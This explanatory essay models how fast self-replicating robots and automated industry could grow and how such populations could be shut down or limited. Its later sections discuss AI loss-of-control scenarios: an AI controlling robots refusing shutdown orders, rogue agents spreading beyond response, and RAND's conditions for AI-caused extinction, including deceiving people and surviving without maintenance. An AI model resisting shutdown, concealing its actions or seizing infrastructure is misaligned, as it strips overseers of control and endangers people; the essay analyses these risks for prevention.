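Growth is exponential only while every input grows with the population. Twice as many robots need twice as much plastic, electricity, floor space and bought parts each month. If any of these fails to keep up, some robots cannot work, and b falls.

A fixed stock of vitamins sets the simplest limit. One replicator might start with enough vitamins for 3,000 copies, about the number of spiders in Jensen's asteroid plan. After eleven doublings there are 2,048 robots, and 2,047 sets of vitamins are gone. The remaining 953 sets are enough for less than half of the next doubling, so growth stops at 3,001 robots. The population reaches that limit in under 12 days if it doubles daily, or in just under a year if it doubles monthly. A stock of 6,000 sets would allow only one more doubling.

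With a steady supply of vitamins, the population can grow linearly but not exponentially. If people deliver S kits a year, it can grow by at most S robots a year, however fast its printers are. With 10,000 kits a year, going from 10,000 robots to 20,000 takes at least a year, and going from 20,000 to 40,000 takes at least two. Breakdowns also limit the population's size. If d = 0.2 and nobody reuses the parts of broken robots, the population levels off at 50,000, because all 10,000 kits a year then go into replacements.

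If the supplier is also growing, the robot population has no fixed ceiling, but it cannot grow faster than the supplier for long. Suppose chip factories increase their output by 20 percent a year. A robot population that depends on those chips might grow faster at first by using a larger share of the output, but once it uses all of them, its growth slows towards 20 percent a year. Likewise, RepRap printers could spread only as fast as people bought motors and electronics for them.

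### Simulated robots with a limited stock of parts

Researchers at North Dakota State University have simulated a population that runs into this limit. They began by writing a simulator because there was no standard way to simulate self-replicating robots, according to *Decision-Making for Self-Replicating 3D Printed Robot Systems*, a dissertation from the university.

The simulated robots start with 300 units of parts they cannot print (such as motors and processors), 100 units of printed parts and 50 units of raw printing material. They can collect another 500 units of raw material from their surroundings, but they receive no more of the parts they cannot print.

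A normal robot can only collect material. A printer can also turn material into parts, an assembler can also build robots, and a replicator can do all three jobs. Building a normal robot takes one unit of non-printable parts, two units of printed parts and two time-steps. Each extra ability adds the same amount, so a replicator takes three times as many parts and time-steps as a normal robot.

The dissertation compares several algorithms for deciding what each robot should do. In an experiment on how to organise the population, every group followed the same simple rules. Idle robots that could assemble started building the next type of robot in a fixed list if the parts were available. Idle printers printed as long as they had raw material, and all other robots went to collect more.

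The experiment compared six ways of dividing up the abilities, with 100 runs of each. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of robots that 300 units of non-printable parts could supply:

| Robots that can print or assemble | After 30 steps | After 50 steps | After 70 steps | Limit from parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original replicator | 13 | 19 | 28 | 300 |
| Only the original printer and assembler | 14 | 20 | 29 | 300 |
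| All robots, as replicators | 16 | 39 | 84 | 100 |
| All robots, as printers or assemblers | 41 | 129 | 137 | 150 |
| Replicators, alongside normal robots | 23 | 66 | 142 | 150 |
| Printers and assemblers, alongside normal robots | 44 | 164 | 166 | 180 |

The populations that relied on their original machines grew at a roughly constant rate, because one assembler can finish only a limited number of robots in a given time. The mixture of printers, assemblers and normal robots grew fastest, since specialised robots take fewer resources to build than replicators. This population almost quadrupled between steps 30 and 50, then gained only one or two robots in the next 20 steps because it had nearly run out of non-printable parts.

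In another test, the researchers doubled the non-printable parts in the basic robot. After 30 steps, the fastest-growing mixture had about 45 robots, about the same as before. After 70 steps, it had 102 instead of 166. Early growth is therefore a poor predictor of how large a population with a fixed stock of these parts will become.

Breakdowns affected growth just as much. Normally, an assembler had a 0.1 percent chance of losing its ability to assemble during each step of work. With a 15 percent chance, the fastest-growing mixture reached only 17 robots after 70 steps, about the same as the population that relied on its original printer and assembler. In the simulation, the original, factory-made machines were ten times less likely to fail, so relying on them for all assembly was no longer a disadvantage.

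The simulated copies can also get worse with each generation. Half of new robots are of lower quality than the robot that built them, and only 5 percent are better. With these settings, a line of copies would take about eight generations on average to fall from perfect quality to the point where robots stop working.

A time-step has no fixed length, so the simulation cannot be used to estimate how many days a doubling would take. It also treats motors, processors and cables as interchangeable and does not model ordinary ageing. To illustrate the idea, the researchers built a slightly modified Snappy printer and a small tracked robot that could find a spool of filament but not pick it up. Neither machine could assemble anything.

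### Estimates from the value of factories

A network of factories has no single copying time, so researchers estimate its doubling time from the value of its equipment. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how long American manufacturing would take to produce equipment worth as much as the equipment it already has.

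For 2022, they give $5.4 billion of equipment and buildings and $2.6 billion of value added (the value of a year's output minus the materials and services used to make it). Both totals should be in trillions. American manufacturing employs about 13 million people, so $2.6 billion would be only $200 per worker. The mistake does not affect the estimate, which depends only on the ratio of the two totals.

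Equipment worth $5.4 that adds $2.6 of value a year pays for itself in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a doubling time of about two years. But if every new machine starts producing as soon as it is ready, the growth rate is 2.6 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 0.48 a year, and the equipment doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 1.4 years. If equipment also wears out at 8 percent a year, doubling takes about 1.7 years.

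They then adjust their figure. Robots would have to replace human workers, which costs money, but the factories could run day and night. Better management by AI might also shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, though building complex factories takes time. Their final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate, to which they give less weight, starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works three times as many hours as a person who earns $40,000 a year and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year and it pays for itself in five months. But a growing population would soon need new factories, and building them in a few months would be very expensive. This raises the estimated doubling time to one or two years, or about one year with cheap AI labour.

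Elsewhere in the note, they say that the first doublings would probably take a few years. That seems a safer reading of their evidence, since the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and even high-demand products such as solar panels and smartphones have taken about two.

### Counting the suppliers

Dividing manufacturing's equipment by its value added leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers depend on. Binder includes them by combining the input-output tables described earlier with data on the equipment each industry owns.

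A made-up economy with only two industries shows how the method works. Making $1 of machines a year uses up 50 cents of steel. Both industries need $1 of machines for every $1 of yearly output, and nothing wears out. If the economy makes M dollars of machines a year, it also has to make 0.5M of steel, so it needs 1.5M of machines in total. When everything grows at a rate g, the new machines must equal g times the existing ones:

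M = g × 1.5M, so g = 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67 a year

This economy doubles in about a year. Counting only the machine factories would give g = 1 and a doubling time of about eight months, which is too short because the steel mills also need new machines.

Binder solves the same kind of equation for about 400 industries at once:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow. The largest g that balances the equation is the fastest rate at which the whole economy can grow. Von Neumann also worked out how to find this maximum.

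Binder estimates that the economy could double roughly every year, assuming that AI can do all the work people do, that machines have replaced every worker, and that the economy reinvests all its output. He keeps American production methods as they were in 2017. If factories run at emergency rates, the economy doubles in ten to eleven months. Allowing for construction delays and poorer ores raises this to about 14 months, while running every factory around the clock would lower it to about nine.

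According to Binder, even robots and chips that cost ten times as much would make no significant difference, but in his more detailed calculation, raising both the cost of a robot's body and the computing it needs tenfold lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years if factories run at today's rates.

He also estimates that an automated economy could double in four to eight months by changing its methods, without any new technology. It would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. It could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because durability is worth less when the economy grows fast. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so almost all the output of a machine that lasts 30 years comes when the economy is too large for that output to matter much.

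Some of the gain comes from returning to older methods. Since 1947, American factories have mostly improved by using more machinery and fewer workers. When robot labour is cheap, a steel mill with many workers and less machinery can pay for itself sooner. Binder's model selects from American methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for each of 97 kinds of product. He is most confident in the saving from removing what only human workers need. He is less sure how far equipment can be made cheaper, or whether engineers could combine methods from different decades this freely.

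These estimates describe whole industries, not a printer that copies itself or a workshop that prints robot frames and buys motors and chips.

### From today's economy to rapid growth

Even if AI could do all human work tomorrow, today's economy could not start doubling every year, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In Binder's model of the shift toward making machines, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts below what rapid growth requires. He treats the first doubling of electricity generation, which takes four years, as the best indicator of when the whole economy has doubled.

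How much people invest at the start makes surprisingly little difference. In a simplified version of the model, output doubles in about five years if 13 percent of national income goes into automated industry each year, and in about twelve years if only 0.1 percent does. The smaller investment is 130 times lower, but an industry that doubles every year grows 130-fold in about seven years.

In Binder's forecast, the number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. If factories run at emergency rates, it reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. This is faster than Lee's forecast of 10 to 20 years for a similar number. The forecasts don't directly conflict, though, because Binder starts counting only once AI can do every job, including designing and running the new factories.

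### The fastest doubling in nature

Growth could speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, based on how quickly costs have fallen in other industries. They also estimate that sunlight could power about 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025.

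Extending the cost trends across a billionfold increase gives doubling times of a few days in the cautious version, a few hours in the middle version and less than a second in the fastest. No physical factory could double in under a second, so the last figure is mainly evidence that these trends cannot continue that far.

Living things provide a better guide to the limit. Some bacterial populations double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar look for organisms with brains, which might be able to do more complicated work. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A reader commenting on an online version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds duckweed, a small floating plant powered by sunlight that can double in a day or two.

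| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| US manufacturing equipment, all output reinvested, no wear | 1.4 years |
| Binder's automated economy, 2017 methods | About a year |
| Binder's automated economy, faster methods | Four to eight months |
| Rats in good conditions | About six weeks |
| Fruit flies in ideal conditions | Days |

These animals show that complicated bodies can copy themselves quickly, but they get much of what they need ready-made. A fruit fly eats sugars and proteins made by other organisms, much as a modular robot receives finished modules. Duckweed is closer to full closure, since it builds itself from water, air and dissolved minerals, but it cannot make a motor or a chip. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that artificial organisms might multiply first and then switch to building machines, but nobody knows how to design such an organism.

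### Construction delays

A factory uses up steel and concrete long before it produces anything. In a simple version of Binder's model, an economy that would grow at a rate a without delays grows at a slower rate g when every new machine takes T years to enter service:

g = a × e^(−gT)

With a = 0.8 and a delay of six months, g is about 0.59, and the doubling time rises from 10 months to 14. The same delay slows a faster economy proportionally more. If the machines become ten times as productive but the delay stays at six months, the economy doubles every three and a half months, only four times as fast as before.

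Binder expects robots to build around the clock and cites Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build. For his yearly figure, he assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Some waiting is unavoidable because concrete has to harden and furnace linings have to cure.

Chip factories are a more serious problem because they need very specialised equipment and must be adjusted for a long time before most of their chips work. Binder doubts that they would hold back the whole economy, because chips are a small part of the equipment it needs and companies could start building more factories early. But he acknowledges that he has not studied this in detail, and that one of the larger categories in his tables could hide a shortage of chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced chipmaking machines, so this is one of the weakest points in the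 estimate.

### Scarce materials

Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of American output. Iron and aluminium ores are plentiful. Copper is scarcer, and his more detailed figures suggest that an economy ten times today's size would have to mine ore with about 0.15 percent copper, down from 0.5 percent now. That would take about three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times more energy. Long before ores became that poor, aluminium could replace copper in most wiring and motors, although the motors would be larger.

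Oil is the exception, because Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown several times over. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double. Davidson and Hadshar add that past predictions of shortages have usually failed because people found substitutes. That is reasonable evidence that shortages won't stop the first few doublings, but not that they won't stop growth to a thousand or a million times the size of today's economy.

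### Tasks that resist automation

If robots can do 95 percent of the work, people still have to do the other 5 percent. Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could take over these tasks. Output could then grow twentyfold before there were too few workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks.

In this argument, human labour limits growth as a fixed stock of vitamins would. Twentyfold growth is only a little more than four doublings, and halving the share of work that needs people would allow only one more doubling. The reply also assumes that the freed workers can do any of the remaining work. If that work depends on rare skills or remote places, as Lee expects, growth could slow well before the economy is 20 times larger.

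### Regulation and the likelihood of rapid growth

Governments could slow growth by restricting robots, refusing permits for factories or limiting the use of land. Binder expects regulation to delay growth but doubts that it could prevent it. If one country bans automated factories, another can build them and become far richer and more powerful, so eventually some government will allow them. This argument is strongest once many countries can build the whole network. Until then, countries without advanced chips depend on the few countries that make them, and an agreement among those few could have a large effect on growth.

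Growth also depends on how much output people choose to reinvest. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, about twice his base estimate. Neither figure includes delays or poorer ores, which would lengthen the 20 months to more than two years. He expects companies and countries to reinvest more than half because any that did not would fall behind. An arms race might have that effect, but a company that makes washing machines will stop building factories when it runs out of customers.

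A forum user who reposted the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair if one reads his yearly doubling as a forecast. The input-output tables can show how fast machines could produce more machines once they need no workers, but not when AI will be able to do the work. In August 2026, Binder wrote that current systems were not close to that point and his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

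## Whether a self-replicating population would be hard to shut down

People usually stop a robot by pressing a switch or sending it a command. A command would also stop a million robots, as long as every robot received it and obeyed. Someone would need to force a shutdown only if a fault kept the robots building after their owners wanted them to stop, if the owners were using the robots to harm other people and didn't want to stop, or if an AI system controlling the robots didn't comply with the order.

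According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry that people will turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as human oversight failing to restrain a general-purpose AI that acts on its own. It also reports that researchers have already found warning signs, such as deception, in advanced AI models.

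Self-replication does not cause robots to malfunction, work for a criminal or take orders from a disobedient AI. A thousand ordinary robots from a factory could do the same. The Foresight Institute, in *Self-replicating machines and risk*, calls self-replication "a poor criterion" for judging whether machines might run out of control or be hijacked. That is reasonable as a statement about causes, but self-replication makes a slow response more dangerous. If 1,000 robots start causing harm and people take three months to respond, they will still face 1,000 if the robots are ordinary, but 8,000 if the robots double in number every month.

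### How quickly people would have to disable the robots

The argument that shutdown would be hard starts from the fact that the robots replace their losses. In the growth equation, b is the number of working copies an average robot adds each year and d is the breakdown rate. If people also disable robots at a rate r, the equation becomes:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d − r)t)

The population shrinks only if r is greater than b − d. If it doubles every year, people who disable robots in a single sweep at the end of each year have to disable more than half of them to shrink the population. If it doubles every month, they have to do this monthly. To keep a population of one million constant, people would have to disable about 1,900 robots a day with yearly doubling, or about 23,000 a day with monthly doubling.

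Disabling slightly more than half is enough in theory but takes a long time. This table shows monthly sweeps against a million robots that double every month:

| Share disabled in each sweep | Change in the population each month | Time to get from a million robots to one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | Never |
| 60% | Falls by 20% | Just over five years |
| 75% | Halves | 20 months |
| 90% | Falls by 80% | 9 months |
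| 99% | Falls by 98% | 4 months |

The real times would probably be longer, because the last robots are likely to be the hardest to find.

People may also be able to disable only a fixed number of robots a day, however many there are. Suppose they can disable 1,000 a day. If the population doubles every month, they can keep it from growing only if it is no larger than about 44,000. Above that, the robots build copies faster than people can disable them, and the gap widens every day. If doubling takes a year, the limit is about 527,000. An early response therefore matters most when the doubling time is short.

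### Whether one survivor could rebuild the population

*Decision-Making for Self-Replicating 3D Printed Robot Systems* presents recovery from losses as an advantage. Robots on a distant or dangerous mission could take more risks, because one survivor with the right abilities could repopulate the whole colony "given sufficient resources and time". The same capacity to recover would make the robots harder to get rid of.

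If a shutdown misses one robot, the population needs about 20 doublings to grow back to a million. That takes 20 years if the population doubles every year, which leaves plenty of time to look for the survivor, but only 20 months if it doubles every month. If people disable 99.9 percent of a million robots and miss the other 1,000, the population recovers in about ten doublings.

A lone survivor might also fail, since Freitas and Merkle expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies. If robots break down at random at a constant rate d and copy themselves at random at a constant rate b, the chance that one robot's descendants all die out is d ÷ b. With b = 1.2, that chance is one in six if d = 0.2 and 58 percent if d = 0.7. With ten survivors and d = 0.2, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in 60 million.

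The survivor argument also assumes that one robot can do everything that copying requires. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that copying will probably take a whole set of factories, which a single surviving robot could not rebuild. If a site needs ten different machines to make copies, and each has an independent 50% chance of surviving an attack, all ten will survive only about one time in a thousand. However, robots might be able to combine surviving machines from several sites.

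A cooperating population might even have a minimum size. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a group of AI programs that tries to add new members. In each period the group loses a fraction μ of its members. If its attempt to add members succeeds, it gains κ new ones for every existing one. The attempt succeeds with probability p, so on average the group grows only if:

κ × p > μ

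If every program works alone, the chance of success, p, does not depend on the size of the group. If they cooperate, p can rise with the number of members. Suppose the group loses 10 percent of its members each period and a success adds 50 percent. To grow, it must succeed more than 20 percent of the time. If ten members succeed 10 percent of the time, the group shrinks by an average of 5 percent a period. If a hundred members succeed 40 percent of the time, the group grows by an average of 10 percent, even though no member has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. One of the observations behind it dates from 1932, when Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

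If robots had a threshold like this, people could stop them by reducing the population below it, without finding every robot. A network of factories probably does have one, since a handful of machines cannot keep a steel mill running. But nobody has measured it, and Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory that does not make precise predictions. A group that is dying out could also start to grow if it gained enough members to pass the threshold. Ecological models like this are new to the study of AI risk. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also used them in *The Ecology of AI Risk* to derive three indicators of risk.

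The remaining part of the argument is that machines in many places are harder to deal with, and the evidence for this comes from software. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior officials advising the US president on a global cyberattack. Many thought that if rogue AI agents were responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. They also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so finding the cause quickly was essential. They recommended preparing a detailed plan before any crisis.

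This is only weak evidence about robots, because it records what people thought during an exercise, and because programs can spread to existing computers much faster than robots can build bodies. The advice about planning is more applicable to robots, because a fast-growing population would leave little time to work out who was responsible.

### Withholding what the robots need

Robots that need chips, feedstock, grid power or a central computer are easier to stop, because people can withhold these things. If the robots can no longer make any copies, b is zero and the population declines at its breakdown rate:

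N(t) = N(0) × e^(−dt)

With d = 0.2, 82 percent of the robots still work after a year, half after three and a half years, and 14 percent after ten. Withholding parts stops the growth, but the existing robots continue what they were doing until they fail. They would probably fail sooner without spare parts, although they could take parts from broken robots.

People might still have to disable the remaining robots, but this would be much easier. In a population with a one-year doubling time and d = 0.2, b is about 0.89. Disabling robots at a rate of 0.69 a year only keeps their number constant while supplies continue, but halves it every nine months once supplies stop.

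Withholding supplies can work even if some suppliers do not take part, because the replication rate b only has to fall below the loss rate d. If replication falls in proportion to supplies, cutting supplies by more than 78 percent would make this population shrink. If the population doubled every month, people would have to cut supplies by almost 98 percent, so even a small remaining supply could keep it growing.

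Stocks also delay the effect. The truckload of electronics in the earlier example would equip 50,000 robots. A population of 1,000 that doubled every month would use it up in less than six months, while one that doubled every year would take almost six years.

Cutting off grid power or central computing would work faster than measures that only affect new robots, because it would also affect existing ones. A robot without grid power stops when its battery runs down, unless it has solar panels or a generator. A robot that relies on a data centre for decisions stops when it loses access, or falls back on what its own processor can do.

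Whether all these measures work depends on who controls the supply of power and parts. A government can order a power company to disconnect a faulty workshop, but it may have no way to cut off another government that makes its own chips and uses its robots for war. People may also hesitate to withhold power or parts from robots that grow their food and run their hospitals.

### Four populations compared

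These differences matter more than whether someone describes a machine as self-replicating:

| Population | What people could withhold | What a survivor could rebuild alone |
|---|---|---|
| Printer with bought parts | Motors, electronics, filament and assembly work | Nothing beyond some printed parts |
| Module builder | Finished modules | As many robots as it has modules for |
| Partly automated industry | Work that only people can do, and everything that depends on it | Very little without the other factories |
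| Self-sufficient population | Nothing essential | Everything, if a complete set of factories survives |

A population of printers like RepRap would be the easiest to stop, since people could simply stop selling it parts or assembling the copies.

A robot that assembles copies of itself from ready-made modules doesn't need a person to do the assembly, but it still depends on a factory for its modules. Freitas and Merkle list about ten early modular designs, and only one included building the modules from simpler parts.

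Amira Abdel-Rahman, who worked on MIT's assembler robots, thinks they are unlikely to rise up against people because they follow programmed steps and have no artificial intelligence (*How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, Science News Explores). The article adds that the robots also depend on ready-made parts.

Lipson, whose laboratories at Cornell and Columbia built modular robots, says runaway replication is not an issue as long as people make the parts. But he expects robots might one day make their own parts from materials that other robots collect, and thinks people would then have to make sure the robots' values matched human ones. He suggests teaching them by example, as parents teach children. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins points out that no set of guidelines can cover every situation, though he is not very worried about a robot takeover.

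The MIT robots need ready-made parts, which is a good reason not to worry about them. Their lack of AI is less reassuring, because someone else could put an AI system in charge of similar modules.

People could stop a partly automated industry from growing by refusing to do the jobs that robots cannot do. This safeguard is stronger when there are more of these jobs and when they are harder to learn. But refusing to work would also stop production of the goods that everyone uses. The safeguard would weaken as companies automated the remaining jobs, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should. Since Davidson and Hadshar expect automated industry to double about once a year at first, governments would probably have time to notice the safeguard weakening.

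A self-sufficient population of the kind Cotra describes would have no human suppliers, so people would have to disable the robots or the factories directly. The factories would be easier to find than the robots because chip plants and steel mills stay in one place and use a lot of power. If only a few plants made an essential part, disabling all of them would have the same effect as withholding that part. But the robots could rebuild a plant if they still had the equipment and materials, so people would have to disable the plants faster than the robots could repair them. *The Industrial Explosion* warns that many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity depend on its control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth would bring that danger sooner.

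### Whether AI could survive without human maintenance

RAND examined this question in a study of human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tested the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to kill everyone. The report was published in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, according to The Sociable.

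According to Vermeer, an AI system would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of these:

- extinction as an objective
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

A disaster that destroyed society would still leave scattered survivors, and even a few thousand people could eventually restore the population. To prevent that, the AI would have to keep acting without power companies or repair crews. The argument that a few survivors can rebuild a population is stronger for humans than for robots, because humans can reproduce without a chip factory.

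The RAND requirement is much less demanding than full self-sufficiency. An AI would have to keep going only until it had finished, which might take a few years. In that time it could use stored parts and robots that still worked. Electricity would probably be a more urgent problem, because power stations and grids need constant attention. Even so, AI systems might be able to manage without people for a few years long before they could do so indefinitely.

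Dependence on people for maintenance may not stop an AI system from destroying them, because a faulty system might act without considering its own survival. Vermeer's team examined only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, so they did not establish how likely any of this is.

### Limits built into the design

Engineers could also design robots with limits on self-replication. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose six layers of protection, modelled on the layered air defences of British warships, for the self-replicating lunar factory that Ellery's group is developing. Sitaker's personal notes, *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (2016), collect ideas that would apply to a wider range of machines. Nobody has tried these limits on a physical machine that makes all its own parts, because no such machine exists.

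One idea is for a central transmitter to broadcast the instructions for each stage of building, so that no robot stores the full program for making another. Pressing an emergency button would then stop all copying. This should work well against a fault in the robots, but it would not help if the people misusing the robots, or the AI controlling them, also controlled the transmitter. Sitaker notes that even a cheap computer now has plenty of memory, so designers would be leaving the program out purely for safety, and others might include it. Robots that were good enough at unfamiliar jobs to run a factory might also be able to work out the assembly steps themselves.

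Another safeguard is to reserve a part or a step for people. In Sitaker's examples, a person shovels raw material into the machine, carries finished parts from one robot to the next, or fits a last fuse in each copy. A general-purpose robot could probably learn any of these jobs. A part that takes a whole industry to make, such as a modern chip, is a much better safeguard. Either limit makes growth depend on human work again, which removes much of the reason for building self-replicating robots.

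Sitaker also suggests using two types of robot that can each make only the other type. People could use either type to produce as many of the other as they liked, but growth would be exponential only if both building programs and all the materials for both were available. This would help prevent accidents, but someone who wanted exponential growth could supply everything.

People could stop a lunar factory from replicating by cutting off either of two supplies. The first is salt, which Ellery and Eiben would send from Earth because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without it, the factory could not make clear glass, silicone plastics or the magnets for its motors. The second is a central lunar supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which the factory needs for tool steel, vacuum tubes and light sensors.

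Ellery and Eiben accept that the salt control would not work on Mars. It would not work on Earth either, because the sea is full of salt. They point out that central depots would cause traffic jams as the number of machines grew. Recycling the scarce material from worn-out machines would also delay the effect of cutting off the supply.

The strictest limit is to let one central factory build all the robots, as in EvoSphere, Eiben's proposed system for evolving robots. Software can combine the robots' designs freely, but only the factory can turn a design into a body. Its operators can shut it down, though existing robots would carry on working. This is probably the most reliable of the limits because the robots in effect no longer replicate, but Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that it rules out exponential growth in productive capacity.

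Sitaker argues that replicating machines should also be large. A living body contains trillions of cells that can divide, and any of them could start doing so out of control. He estimates that the risk falls by a factor of about a quadrillion if the smallest machine that can copy itself is up to a metre across instead of the size of a cell. This estimate assumes that risk depends on the number of separate replicators. Large machines are also easier to find and count. But size doesn't stop people or an AI from building copies deliberately, and there may be a strong economic reason to make machines smaller. Davidson and Hadshar expect smaller machines to copy faster, partly because they have more surface area, relative to their weight, through which to take in material.

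### Limits on the number of generations

A designer could also give each robot a counter that limits the number of generations. The limit would have to be low. In Ellery and Eiben's lunar plan, each machine makes two copies, so the population triples every generation. One machine would become 243 after five generations and about 1.6 million after 13, which Ellery and Eiben round to two million.

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) compares the replication counter to telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres get shorter each time a cell divides, and most human cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions. A limit of 50 would be far too high for robots, since 50 doublings would turn one robot into about a quadrillion.

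Cells can also lose their limit on division. Cancer cells often produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the telomeres and lets the cells keep dividing. After studying this process, Ellery concluded that counting mechanisms are "vulnerable to cancerous runaway".

The same thing could happen to a robot's counter. If an error disabled the counter in one of every million copies, a population that grew to 1.6 million would have about an 80 percent chance of containing at least one robot without a limit. The chance would be about one in 4,000 if the population stopped at 243.

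One such robot would matter because of natural selection. Most random changes to a design would produce a part that did not fit, and the faulty robot would leave few descendants or none. But if an error removed the limit and did no other damage, that robot's descendants would keep multiplying after all the others had stopped, without anyone intending it. After 13 more generations they would be as numerous as the whole original population. Selection worked in much the same way in Spiegelman's test tube, where it favoured the strands that copied fastest.

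### What error-checking can do

Ellery and Eiben's main protection against copying errors is error detection and correction, which computers already use when they store and send data. The parent robot calculates a few extra digits from its design files and passes them on with the copy. The new robot repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, the files contain an error. With enough extra digits, the robot can also locate and correct the error.

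This should be very effective against random errors. A common 32-bit check misses roughly one random error in four billion. If an error disabled the counter in one copy per million, only about one copy in four quadrillion would have such an error and still pass the check. *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing* describes a simulation in which simple machines detect and correct copying errors by sensing only their neighbours. Replication stops when there are no free machines left to join together.

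Error-checking does not protect against deliberate changes, because a person or an AI that rewrites the program can also recalculate the check digits. It does not detect design mistakes, so an error in the original limit would appear in every robot. Because it protects only data, a damaged sensor or a badly made control circuit could still make a robot misbehave.

Ellery and Eiben propose fixing the robots' neural circuits in advance so that the robots could not learn unwanted behaviour. But circuits made in a lunar workshop would vary slightly, so each robot would need some adjustment to work properly. They leave open how to allow this adjustment while preventing other learning.

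Ellery notes that cells may divide by default because they evolved that way, but that a self-replicating machine need not copy itself by default. Designers could make a robot build a copy only if its counter is intact, its files pass the check and it has recently received permission from outside. Most accidental damage would then stop the robot from copying itself.
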